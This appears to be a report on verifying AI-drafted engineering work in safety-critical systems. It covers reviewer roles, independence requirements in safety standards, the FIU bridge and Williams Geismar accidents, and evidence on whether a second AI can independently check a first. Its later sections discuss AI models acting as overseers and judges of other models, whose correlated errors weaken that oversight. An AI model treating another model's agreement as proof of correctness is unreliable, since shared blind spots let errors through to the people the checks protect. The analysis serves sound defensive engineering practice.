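| 5 | Control engineer and test engineer | Whether the trip acts at the right pressure, fast enough, and with a failed sensor | The hazard analysis, simulator tests, valve closing times | Control engineer on the program, safety engineer on whether the result is safe enough |
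| 6 | A named interface owner, perhaps the safety engineer | Whether all three documents use the same pressures, units and assumptions | The three documents side by side | The specialist responsible for the value in question |
| 7 | Approver | Whether the right people did each check and settled their objections | Signed records, open disputes | Approver, who can refuse or send work back |
| 8 | Operator and safety engineer | Whether what the fitters installed removes the original hazard | The finished equipment, the entry in the hazard analysis | Safety engineer |

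The people who know the plant go first because every later check relies on the facts they provide. In Tan's framework, the record for one piece of work can't show whether the earlier work gave it valid inputs. If an operator doesn't mention a bypass until the trip tests, the team has to go back to the hazard analysis and redo most of the checks.

The process engineer might object that the operating procedure forbids opening the bypass. The operator knows better what people actually do on cold mornings, and the process engineer decides what that means for the relief flow. Gren and Dobslaw recommend a similar rule, under which technical staff cannot override experts on questions in the experts' own domain.

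When two experts in the same field disagree, a safety project needs to keep the more cautious assumption until evidence settles the matter, though it can take an expert to tell which assumption is more cautious. A larger relief valve, for example, is not always safer, because a valve much too large for the flow can damage itself by repeatedly opening and slamming shut.

The approver should hear about such disputes even after the team has chosen a way forward. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes an engineering course in which 87 students could delegate much of their software work to AI. The students had to approve the decisions themselves, document unresolved disagreements, and review any change before it entered the team's shared system. The course assessed students and did not test whether these rules help catch more errors, but a record of disagreements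 takes little effort to keep and helps an approver decide what to check.

### Why different reviewers find more than extra reviewers

Suppose a draft contains 20 errors in four classes, say process, control, operation and standards. Each reviewer finds 80% of the errors in their own class and 10% of those in the other classes. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. These numbers are invented.

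A firm assigns four process engineers, whose class holds eight of the errors. All four miss a process error with probability 0.2⁴, and any other error with probability 0.9⁴. The number they should find is

8 × (1 − 0.2⁴) + 12 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 8.0 + 4.1 ≈ 12

With one reviewer for each class, every error faces one person who is good at finding it and three who are not:

20 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9³) ≈ 17

The four process engineers find practically all the errors in their own class, and they spend most of their effort finding the same errors again. It would take 14 process engineers to match the mixed team.

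A team from a single specialty does better only if the errors are heavily concentrated in that specialty. With these catch rates, four process engineers would beat the mixed team if at least 16 of the 20 errors were in process engineering. A firm may know where the errors will be concentrated in a routine job, but it is unlikely to know this for a new design.

Real reviewers' misses are correlated. Two process engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. In the extreme case, their misses overlap completely, so everyone misses any error that the best-placed reviewer misses. Reviewers may also miss the same errors because they all work from the same incomplete draft. The last column of the table illustrates shared misses using Siddique's figure of 12% for errors that everyone misses, spread evenly over the classes.

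| Team | Independent misses | Complete overlap | Independent, but everyone misses the same 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four process engineers | 12.1 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| One reviewer for each class | 17.1 | 16.0 | 15.0 |

If four process engineers would all catch the same errors, together they find no more than one would alone. A mixed team loses little to this kind of overlap, because most of the errors it finds in a given class are caught by the one member who knows that class. It loses more when all its members share a blind spot, and adding someone from a fifth discipline won't help if that person reads the same draft. In the vessel example, it would be more useful to send someone to look at the pipes.

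The model counts all errors equally and ignores false alarms, which reviewers may raise more often outside their own field. But its main result assumes only that people are much better at finding errors in their own field. Where that is true, a firm that can afford one more reviewer should usually look for someone who knows something the others don't.

### How divided checking fails

The process engineer for the vessel specifies that the trip should act at 9 bar above atmospheric pressure. The control engineer works in absolute pressure, which is about 1 bar higher, so the program acts at a reading of 10. But the sensor measures pressure above atmospheric, so the steam stays on until 10 bar, when the relief valve is already opening. The specification is right, the program does what its author intended, and the sensor works, so someone has to compare all three to see the error.

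Using the invented numbers again, suppose four of the 20 errors lie at such interfaces, where each reviewer in the mixed team has only the 10% chance of finding each error. Together they find about 1.4 of the four on average, or none if the firm tells them to stick to their own fields. Adding a fifth person who is responsible for the interfaces and finds 80% of the errors there raises the average from 1.4 to about 3.5, provided the others still look outside their fields.

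Accidents that predate AI drafting show how this happens. In March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), places the failure in the joint where two truss members met the deck. The designer, FIGG, had made errors in its calculations for that joint. According to Construction Dive, the load on the joint was almost double FIGG's figure, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength.

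A second firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design but not the joints or the stages of construction, so the peer review on file did not cover the part that failed. The firm was not qualified for such reviews under Florida's rules, and its budget did not cover the missing checks. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that Berger admitted its review was limited and that FIGG had never authorised anything less than a full one.

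Cracks appeared in a joint of the Florida International University pedestrian bridge before it collapsed. Global Construction Review reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted the designer, the builder, a consulting engineer, the university and the state transport department for not stopping the work and closing the road. The state had oversight of the project but had delegated it to the university, the NTSB notes. In *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities in such projects.

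A 2013 explosion that killed two employees at a Louisiana plant is closer to the pressure-vessel example. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes the accident. The plant had two reboilers, heat exchangers that supplied heat to a distillation column. In 2001 the company, Williams, added valves so that staff could clean one reboiler while the other ran. The relief valve that protected both reboilers was on top of the column, so closing the new valves left an idle reboiler without that protection. In 2013 a supervisor probably let hot water into the idle reboiler, which contained liquid propane. The propane expanded, and the reboiler burst about three minutes later.

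Anyone who looked only at the relief valve, or only at the new valves, could have found nothing wrong. The CSB found weaknesses in the review of the change, the safety review before start-up and the later hazard analyses, all of which should have caught the hazard. The trade magazine ISHN lists another finding, that the company failed to effectively complete a hazard-analysis recommendation intended to protect the reboiler that burst. OHS Insider concludes that the final fix has to address the hazard team's original concern, which is the purpose of step 8 in the allocation above. The CSB also recommended defining "standby" and "out-of-service" and stating the pressure relief that equipment needs in each condition. An operator is well placed to check whether a draft covers all such conditions.

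Reviewers may also do less because they know someone else will check. Suppose each of two reviewers would catch 80% of errors alone. If their misses are independent and both work as hard as they would alone, together they catch 96%. If each relies on the other and catches only 55%, the pair catches about 80%, the same as one reviewer working alone. A firm can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a written question that nobody else will answer, such as "By what routes can steam reach the vessel?"

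AI adds a way for the division of verification to fail before checking starts. Few mechanical engineers could write trip logic, so those who needed it used to have to ask a control engineer, who brought the missing knowledge. Now a mechanical engineer can ask an AI to size a relief valve and receive plausible trip logic in the same answer, without noticing that the work now includes control engineering.

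Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's abilities. This is only indirect evidence, because those tasks were beyond the AI's abilities, not outside the user's field. But in either case, people have to notice that they can no longer judge the answer. One warning sign is that the engineer can't say which unusual cases matter or why one design would be better than another. A more dependable safeguard is to list the fields a job touches before anyone writes a prompt, and to name a person for each. If no one is named for control, the team knows it needs a control engineer, however good the AI's logic looks.

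### How engineering firms assign the roles

Recent accounts from engineering firms mostly describe responsibilities by department. The ACEC Research Institute advises engineering leaders to define which activities always need professional review. It advises project leaders to ensure that AI-assisted work gets this review before it enters a deliverable, and technology leaders to test AI tools and monitor them as the models change. The institute chose its interviewees for their range of views, so its report does not measure how many firms follow these practices. The advice assigns responsibility for ensuring that a review takes place, but each project still has to find the person who knows about the bypass.

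Some firms also separate those who promote AI from those who limit its risks. In Engineering Inc.'s *AI Risks Get Real*, Nick Decker of the software company Egnyte gives engineers and an innovation group the job of moving fast, and a governance team that of minimising risk without blocking innovation. This division may help a firm choose its tools sensibly, but a governance team is unlikely to know whether a relief valve is large enough.

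The engineering firm IMEG uses its specialists earlier in the process. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, the firm's chatbot returns information only from internal libraries, which the leaders of each technical discipline review and validate. One specialist's check then benefits everyone who asks about the subject. But the check covers only the source material, not whether the person asking has applied it to the right case. For example, someone who doesn't know about a second steam supply could still misapply a correct guide to relief valves.

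Most of these arrangements cover only one firm, but a building or plant usually involves several. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to share their AI policies with clients, architects, building-services engineers and others on a project, and to make sure the policies align. An architect would then know that the structural engineers use AI, but would also need to know which column sizes on the current drawing came from an AI and whether anyone has checked them.

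## What safety standards require of an independent verifier

For the most dangerous systems, safety standards restrict who may check a firm's work by prescribing how independent the checker must be of the people who produced it. Most of these rules date from a time when people wrote every calculation and program, and they are harder to apply when an engineer has prompted an AI and corrected its answer.

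### Three forms of independence

Independence means the checker is separate from the producer in the knowledge they use, their management and their funding. The usual definition comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers systems, software and hardware. The definition below is from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), which covers only software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorses the 2004 edition, with exceptions, for safety software in nuclear plants.

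Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in the development and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. This protects against their sharing the developers' misunderstandings. In the pressure-vessel example, a verifier who begins with the plant might find the bypass, whereas one who begins with the AI's hazard analysis is told that a stuck control valve is the worst case. Verifiers should also use their own tools, or test any shared tool for faults that could hide errors in the work.

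Managerial independence means the verifiers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report to the project's management without needing the developers' approval. It protects against a manager who steers the verifiers away from a weak part of the system or holds back a finding until after delivery.

Financial independence means that the developers do not control the verification budget. Otherwise, they could use the money meant for checking to cover the overrun on a late project. NASA's software assurance standard does not require the verifiers to control the money themselves, as long as they have enough to finish. The peer review of the Florida bridge had a related problem, since the reviewer's budget did not cover checking the joint that failed.

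Projects often achieve only some of this independence. In what IEEE calls the classical form, a separate organisation has all three kinds, and regulations and standards generally require this form where an error could kill people. In the modified form, a main contractor manages both the developers and the verifiers, which weakens managerial independence. In the integrated form, the verifiers work beside the developers, who get answers sooner but may influence how the verifiers see the problem. When a company verifies its own work, all three kinds are weaker. IEEE warns that such a team may overlook an error because it works from the same assumptions that hid the error from the developers.

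According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence from the Space Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. It was not financially independent, since part of its money for checking the software came from the programme.

More separation also has a drawback. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further the verifiers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

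### How the requirements rise with the stakes

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires the functional safety assessment to be done by an independent person, department or organisation, depending on the level of independence needed. The assessor judges from the evidence whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department or organisation is separate from those that did the work.

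The standard's safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3 it gives two options, and Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* notes that the choice depends on the organisation and other factors. The stricter option suits a firm with little experience of similar designs, or with a design that is unusually complex or new. Drafting the work with an AI system new to the firm also seems a good reason to choose it.

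ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has four grades of independence for its confirmation measures, which are reviews of key documents, audits of the process and the functional safety assessment:

- At I0, the measure is only a recommendation, but if the firm carries it out, someone other than the author must do it.
- At I1, the firm must carry it out, again with someone other than the author.
- At I2, the reviewer must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior.
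- At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists the objectives a project must meet and marks those that need independence. The table compares the standards' rules on independence, but each standard has its own scale, so grades in the same column are not equivalent.

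| Standard | What the rule covers | Lowest grade | Second grade | Third grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | Functional safety assessment | SIL 1: independent person | SIL 2: person or department | SIL 3: department or organisation | SIL 4: independent organisation |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Functional safety assessment | A: no requirement | B: I0 | C: I2 | D: I3 |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Review of the hazard analysis | A: I3 | B: I3 | C: I3 | D: I3 |
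| DO-178C | Objectives that need independence | D: 2 of 26 | C: 5 of 62 | B: 18 of 69 | A: 30 of 71 |
| IEEE 1012-2004 | Form of independent verification and validation | 1: not stated | 2: not stated | 3: modified | 4: classical |
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Checking of nuclear designs | Someone other than the original designer | Same | Same | Same |

Safety standards differ on who counts as independent. Appendix B, the US quality-assurance rule for nuclear plants, lets the checker come from the same organisation as the designer. Even at level A, which covers software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, DO-178C requires only that the verifier be someone other than the developer of the item. A colleague on the designer's or developer's own team can qualify under these two rules but could not carry out a SIL 4 assessment.

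At DO-178C's levels C and D, the few objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance, such as whether the project followed its plans, so an engineer may verify their own level C code. The standard's independence rules also do not require a second engineer to read level C code written by an AI.

The row for hazard analyses has the same entry throughout, and the requirement applies even when the analysis concludes that ordinary quality management is enough. If the reviewer's independence depended on the grade the analysis produces, an analyst who graded a hazard too low would also weaken the check that might reveal the mistake. This matters for AI drafts because the models Wu and colleagues tested sometimes graded hazards too low.

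Appendix B requires measures to check that a design is adequate, as summarised in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Test Documentation for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013), but it does not set levels of independence. According to EFCOG's *NQA-1 Comparison Matrix*, the nuclear industry's quality standard, NQA-1, adds that verifiers must have enough authority, access to management, and independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

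The strictest grades of independence in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply to people who mostly judge other people's checks. Under ISO 26262, the assessor considers the results of earlier reviews and audits, according to the car-industry site 42how. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says the assessor needs evidence and that "verbal statements are not enough". But an assessor who receives a signed record of a check will not normally repeat the calculation. NASA accepts that nobody can independently verify every part of a project's software, and directs the effort to the greatest risks. A project can therefore have an outside organisation as its assessor and still contain calculations that only their author has examined.

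### Independence and competence

A verifier needs to be competent as well as independent of the author. The draft first edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) put competence in an informative, or non-binding, annex. The 2010 edition made competence a requirement for everyone with responsibilities under the standard, including assessors.

The firm has to judge each person's competence for the particular application. An engineer with 20 years in railway signalling may be highly qualified to assess a level crossing but not a chemical reactor. The firm must consider each person's engineering knowledge of the application area and the technology, knowledge of safety engineering and the law, training, qualifications and relevant experience. It must judge competence more rigorously when a failure would do more harm, the integrity level is higher or the design is newer. The standard sets no minimum number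 of years and requires no particular degree.

Competence also affects how a firm can meet the independence rules. According to IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a large company with a skilled assessment group under separate management may be able to provide the "independent organisation" itself. A small company may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person. Assessment companies sell this service. Intertek (2026), for example, offers to act as the independent organisation at SIL 3 and above. Such a company is independent and knows the standard, but the client still has to check whether the assessor it sends knows the client's kind of plant.

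An outsider can acquire some of that knowledge. The National Academies committee wanted independent teams to have members who know the system or whose background lets them learn about it quickly. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the procedure for the agency's independent verifiers, requires a team to build its own understanding of the system, its goals and the environment it will operate in. The team should document this understanding, maintain it throughout the project, and plan early for any training it needs, including mission-specific training.

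Under the same procedure, verifiers ask whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. A verifier can begin to answer the first question from the specification alone, but the other two require some knowledge of what can go wrong in space, which a reviewer has no time to acquire if they must sign an AI draft the day after receiving it.

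An independent verifier needs more than expertise. NASA's software handbook reports that new people using new methods found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

A rough formula shows why a project needs both qualities. Let *s* be the share of a draft's errors that the checker would also make, because checker and producer misunderstand the same thing. Let *c* be the chance that the checker catches one of the other errors. The share of errors that the checker catches is then

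(1 − *s*) × *c*

With invented values, consider three people who might check a relief-valve calculation:

- An outsider who knows nothing about chemical plants shares few of the author's misunderstandings (*s* = 0.05) but recognises few errors (*c* = 0.2), and catches 19%.
- The expert who wrote the calculation is good at finding errors (*c* = 0.8) but shares most of the misunderstandings behind it (*s* = 0.7), and catches 24%.
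- A second expert who formed their own view of the plant (*s* = 0.1, *c* = 0.8) catches 72%.

The author and the outsider do about equally badly, for opposite reasons. But only the outsider formally meets the independence rule, so a firm that looks only at the organisation chart will choose the outsider.

NQA-1 normally restricts when the author's supervisor may verify a design, but it lifts the restriction if the supervisor is the only person in the organisation competent to do so. The nuclear industry thus prefers a less independent checker to one who cannot judge the design. A firm could instead hire an outside expert who is both competent and independent, but this costs more.

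### Whether the prompter is the producer or the reviewer

Suppose a process engineer asks an AI to size the relief valve on the pressure vessel. The engineer supplies the heater data and tells the AI to assume that the steam control valve sticks open, then corrects two units in the answer and files it. The firm's form has a box for who prepared the calculation and another for who checked it. Since the AI did the calculation, the engineer may be tempted to list the AI as the preparer and themselves as the checker.

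NQA-1's restriction on supervisors suggests why this is wrong. Unless no one else is competent, a supervisor may verify a design only if they did not prescribe a single design approach, rule out design considerations or set the design inputs. A supervisor who did any of these shaped the design, even if someone else did the calculations. The prompter supplied the inputs, chose the case to calculate and, without realising it, ruled out the bypass.

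The engineer who wrote the prompt is not independent under the other definitions either. IEC 61508 requires an independent person to be separate from the activity, and IEEE 1012 excludes anyone who took part in the development. The engineer will judge the AI's answer against the same understanding of the plant that went into the prompt.

Before AI, an engineer would write a calculation, review it and pass it to a colleague for an independent check. Nobody counted the engineer's own review as that check. With AI, the engineer prompts the tool and then reads and corrects its output, but a colleague should still check the result. If the firm counts the engineer's corrections as the independent check, it leaves out the colleague's review, although the form looks as complete as before.

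The formula above gives a rough idea of what the firm loses without a colleague's check. Suppose the AI's draft contains ten errors. The engineer misses five because they come from misunderstandings in the prompt that the engineer shares, and catches 60% of the other five, which leaves seven errors. A colleague who catches 72% of those leaves about two. Without the colleague, all seven go through. The errors that survive the first check are probably harder to find than average, so the colleague might catch fewer, but the loss would still be large.

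An opposing reading is that the AI is one more tool. Engineers have used programs to calculate stresses for decades, and nobody lists the program as the author. On this view, the engineer who chose the task and accepted the result is the author, and a colleague checks the work as before.

Treating the AI as a tool and the person who prompts it as the author is coherent, and it seems the right way to assign responsibility, because a program cannot be held responsible for a design. But it also means that the prompter is not the independent reviewer. A firm cannot treat the AI as a tool when naming the author and then treat it as a colleague to claim that the work was independently checked.

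The opposing reading also requires the prompter to have an author's competence. Someone who uses a stress program has to choose the supports and loads, but a language model can choose them for a prompter who does not know the subject.

The roles are less clear when the engineer had no part in the request. In a workflow like the one Cheng and colleagues describe, an AI could compare a customer's new requirements with the old ones overnight and update the design. An engineer who first sees the result in the morning did not choose the inputs. This engineer may well be independent under the wording of IEEE 1012, and could be a good reviewer with the right knowledge. However, no competent person produced the draft, so the engineer has to understand the design as well as its author should, while also questioning it as a reviewer.

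A cautious firm could treat the first engineer who accepts an AI-generated draft as its author and have a second engineer review it. This takes two people's time and may exceed what the standards require for less critical work, but the extra hours seem well worth it for a SIL 3 trip or a car's hazard analysis.

The colleague reviewing the work can lose independence too. If they reject the relief-valve calculation, ask the AI for another and approve that one, they have become the author of the new version and someone else has to check it. When drafting was slower, a reviewer would usually send the work back. With AI, fixing a problem may be quicker than describing it, so the change of role is easy to miss. The project's records should therefore show who wrote the prompt, chose the inputs and edited the result for each version.

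### Whether LLM-written code can satisfy IEC 61508

Some specialists doubt that code from a large language model (LLM) can meet these standards at all, whoever reviews it. In July 2025, Les Chambers suggested a debate on the System Safety mailing list about how engineers could protect the public, given what he called the "inexorable replacement of procedural code by LLMs" in safety-critical systems. Peter Ladkin (2025) replied in *AI Hallucination Cases* that "inexorable" was completely misplaced. He wrote that "the quick answer is 'no'" to the question of whether LLM-developed code can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262.

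Ladkin's reason is that IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. An LLM's output might state that all of them had been met, but he thought no human would take that seriously. He added that, as far as he knew, none of these regimes provided for LLM-generated procedural code. This is one specialist's view in a forum post, not a ruling by a standards body.

The argument is convincing against a model that does the whole job alone, but weaker against a team whose engineers write the specification, let an AI draft the code, and then review, test and document it themselves. A current model could produce 50 documents in an afternoon, so the number required is not much of an obstacle, but the documents must be true. A test report is useful only if someone ran the test, and a review record only if a competent person did the review.

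So the answer may depend on what "developed by an LLM" means. If people carry out the activities that the standard requires and the AI only drafts the code, Ladkin's argument about documentation does not rule the code out. The lack of a specific provision doesn't rule it out either, but it means the firm must persuade its assessor without an agreed method. The rules on software tools may be a harder obstacle.

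In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ellims (2025) replied to Ladkin that UN regulations on vehicle brakes require manufacturers to make specific work products available to the licensing bodies. He thought these corresponded closely to the work products of ISO 26262. A licensing body cannot tell from a hazard analysis alone whether an engineer analysed the hazards or accepted an AI-generated draft, so it too depends on an honest record of who did what.

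Much of the work on new standards that Ladkin describes concerns a different problem, AI that runs in the finished product. None of the people he knew who were preparing the third edition of IEC 61508 saw how a deep neural network could meet its software requirements. Many of them were also writing ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use such networks in critical systems with other safeguards around them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) also deals with products that contain machine learning. An installed trip program that AI drafted contains no neural network, so rules for such products do not determine who should check it.

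Thomas and Wagner deal directly with AI as a drafting aid. They classify its uses by how independently the model works, how much effect its output has and how observable the artefact is, then compare the safeguards with those that engineers already apply to conventional automation. They conclude that LLMs can bring substantial benefits but pose a significant development risk without appropriate safeguards. Their proposed guidelines are not binding.

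Observability could help a firm decide where to assign its few independent experts. A reviewer can read all of a 30-line trip program and test it on a simulator. A hazard analysis of 200 rows is just as easy to read, but the reader cannot see what it leaves out. If the firm can spare only one independent expert, that person is probably more useful on the hazard analysis, even if the program looks more technical.

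## Whether a second AI or a software tool can be the independent check

A firm with one independent expert and several AI drafts a day will probably consider having a second AI check the drafts the expert doesn't. The practical case is good. An AI can go through a 200-row hazard analysis in minutes, repeat the check after every revision, and never get tired, although the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that someone has to divide up long documents first.

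An AI can also make comparisons that people don't have time to make. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) estimates that a car-software project at NVIDIA may need to review tens of millions of pairs of artefacts, which would take people tens of thousands of working days. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) describes other jobs for AI, such as writing tests from a plain-language description, or working out what old code is for and writing the requirements it never had.

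The main objection to relying on a second AI is common-cause error, in which the producer and the checker make the same mistake because they use the same source. The source may be a document. If no drawing shows the bypass on the pressure vessel, a second AI that reads the same drawings will probably accept the relief valve too. The shared source may also be training data, since models from different companies learn from many of the same textbooks and programs, including ones that contain errors. On present evidence, a second AI is worth running as an extra check, but a firm shouldn't count it as the independent one.

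### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, so the calculated benefit is very large.

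*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

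Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce by chance, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Experience didn't prevent the problem either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

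The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The paper concludes only that using separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and does not claim that the method never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the same specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-case run, 27 of these programs never failed, but there were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such inputs would be expected.

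The problem was again geometry. One condition is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too big, because a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them all. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, though none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all.

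Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

Majority voting still reduced the errors. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. The same number of inputs, 419, caused at least two programs in each of the three languages to fail. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but the common one remained whenever two members of the trio had made it.

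### What correlation costs

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the errors in a draft, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. At *r* = 0 they miss errors independently, and at *r* = 1 they miss exactly the same ones. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*² is the share of errors both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest is the increase from their tendency to miss the same errors. If each checker misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% at *r* = 0 and 12% at *r* = 0.5, or 40 and 120 out of 1,000.

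A second checker helps the firm only by catching errors that the first let through. It misses a share *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of those, which is 60% at *r* = 0.5. An AI that catches 80% of all errors in a trial would therefore catch only 40% of the errors that the first checker missed. A person who catches only 40% of errors overall would be just as useful if their misses were unrelated to the first AI's.

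Correlation between the checkers' misses matters more as the checkers improve. If each misses 2% of errors, both miss 0.04% of errors at *r* = 0 and about 1% at *r* = 0.5. In the second case, a firm that multiplied the two miss rates together would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 25.

A firm can roughly estimate *r* from its own past mistakes. It could collect 100 errors that were found late in earlier projects, give both AIs the original drafts, and count the errors each one misses. If each misses 20 and four of those are the same, their misses look independent. If 12 are the same, the estimate of *r* is 0.5. The firm should leave out any project whose errors might be in the models' training data. A hundred errors is a small sample, but this would still be better than assuming a value.

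### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

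Two models' mistakes overlapped more when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. The overlap also increased with the models' accuracy, even after controlling for company and architecture. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore provides less independence than it seems to, particularly if the firm buys each supplier's best model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

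*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The observed agreement counts whether the models favour the same answer, right or wrong, and how strongly. Among 130 models, *κ* rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

Both papers also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to what an AI reviewer does. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. It understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' actual accuracy.

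These results are weaker evidence against using a second AI as a check than they seem. The models tested are now old. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options are often written to tempt people, and neither paper reports how often two human experts choose the same wrong option. Choosing the same wrong option also differs from *r*, which depends on how often both checkers miss an error.

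A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

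This is a reason for a safety project not to decide by majority vote among models or treat their agreement as proof. If one model in five flags a relief valve as too small, the process engineer should look at it, even though checking every such warning brings more false alarms, as it does with human reviewers.

Another way to lower *r* is to use a different kind of checker. Sigloch and Benzmüller argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) that a model asked to check its own output inherits the biases that caused the error. Their system checks damage reports on medical devices. It uses fixed rules to compare dates, serial numbers and other exact facts with the source, and uses a neural measure of similarity only for free text. It detected over 83% of the made-up exact facts and 72% of the made-up statements. A rule that compares serial numbers shares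 no training data with the model that wrote the report, but both rely on the same source file. If a technician typed the wrong serial number in that file and the model copied it, the rule won't catch the error.

### A preregistered test of AI verifiers

The best evidence in favour of AI checkers comes from *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026). The study tested whether an AI that writes a program can also supply the evidence that the program works, or whether another AI does this better. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses before the main runs.

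Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services in Python, one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. It worked from a specification of ten requirements and a few visible tests for each service, and wrote its own tests as well. Sion and April wrote the specification, hidden tests and faults for the first service themselves, and had models from two other companies write them for the other two.

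Each of the 46 faults was one small change to a correct reference program that the hidden tests could detect but the visible tests could not. Sion and April then measured how many faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs. A false oracle here is a test that rejects correct behaviour.

| Who wrote the tests | What they were based on | Faults detected | Genuine false oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
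| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own program | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then program | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then program | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Giving the verifier a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, was enough to raise detection from 85.1% to 95.4%. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, the builder's tests detected one more often, and 34 were ties, a split unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). The gain came from the payments and booking services. On equipment loans, the builder and every version of the same-model verifier detected the same 14 of 15 faults each time.

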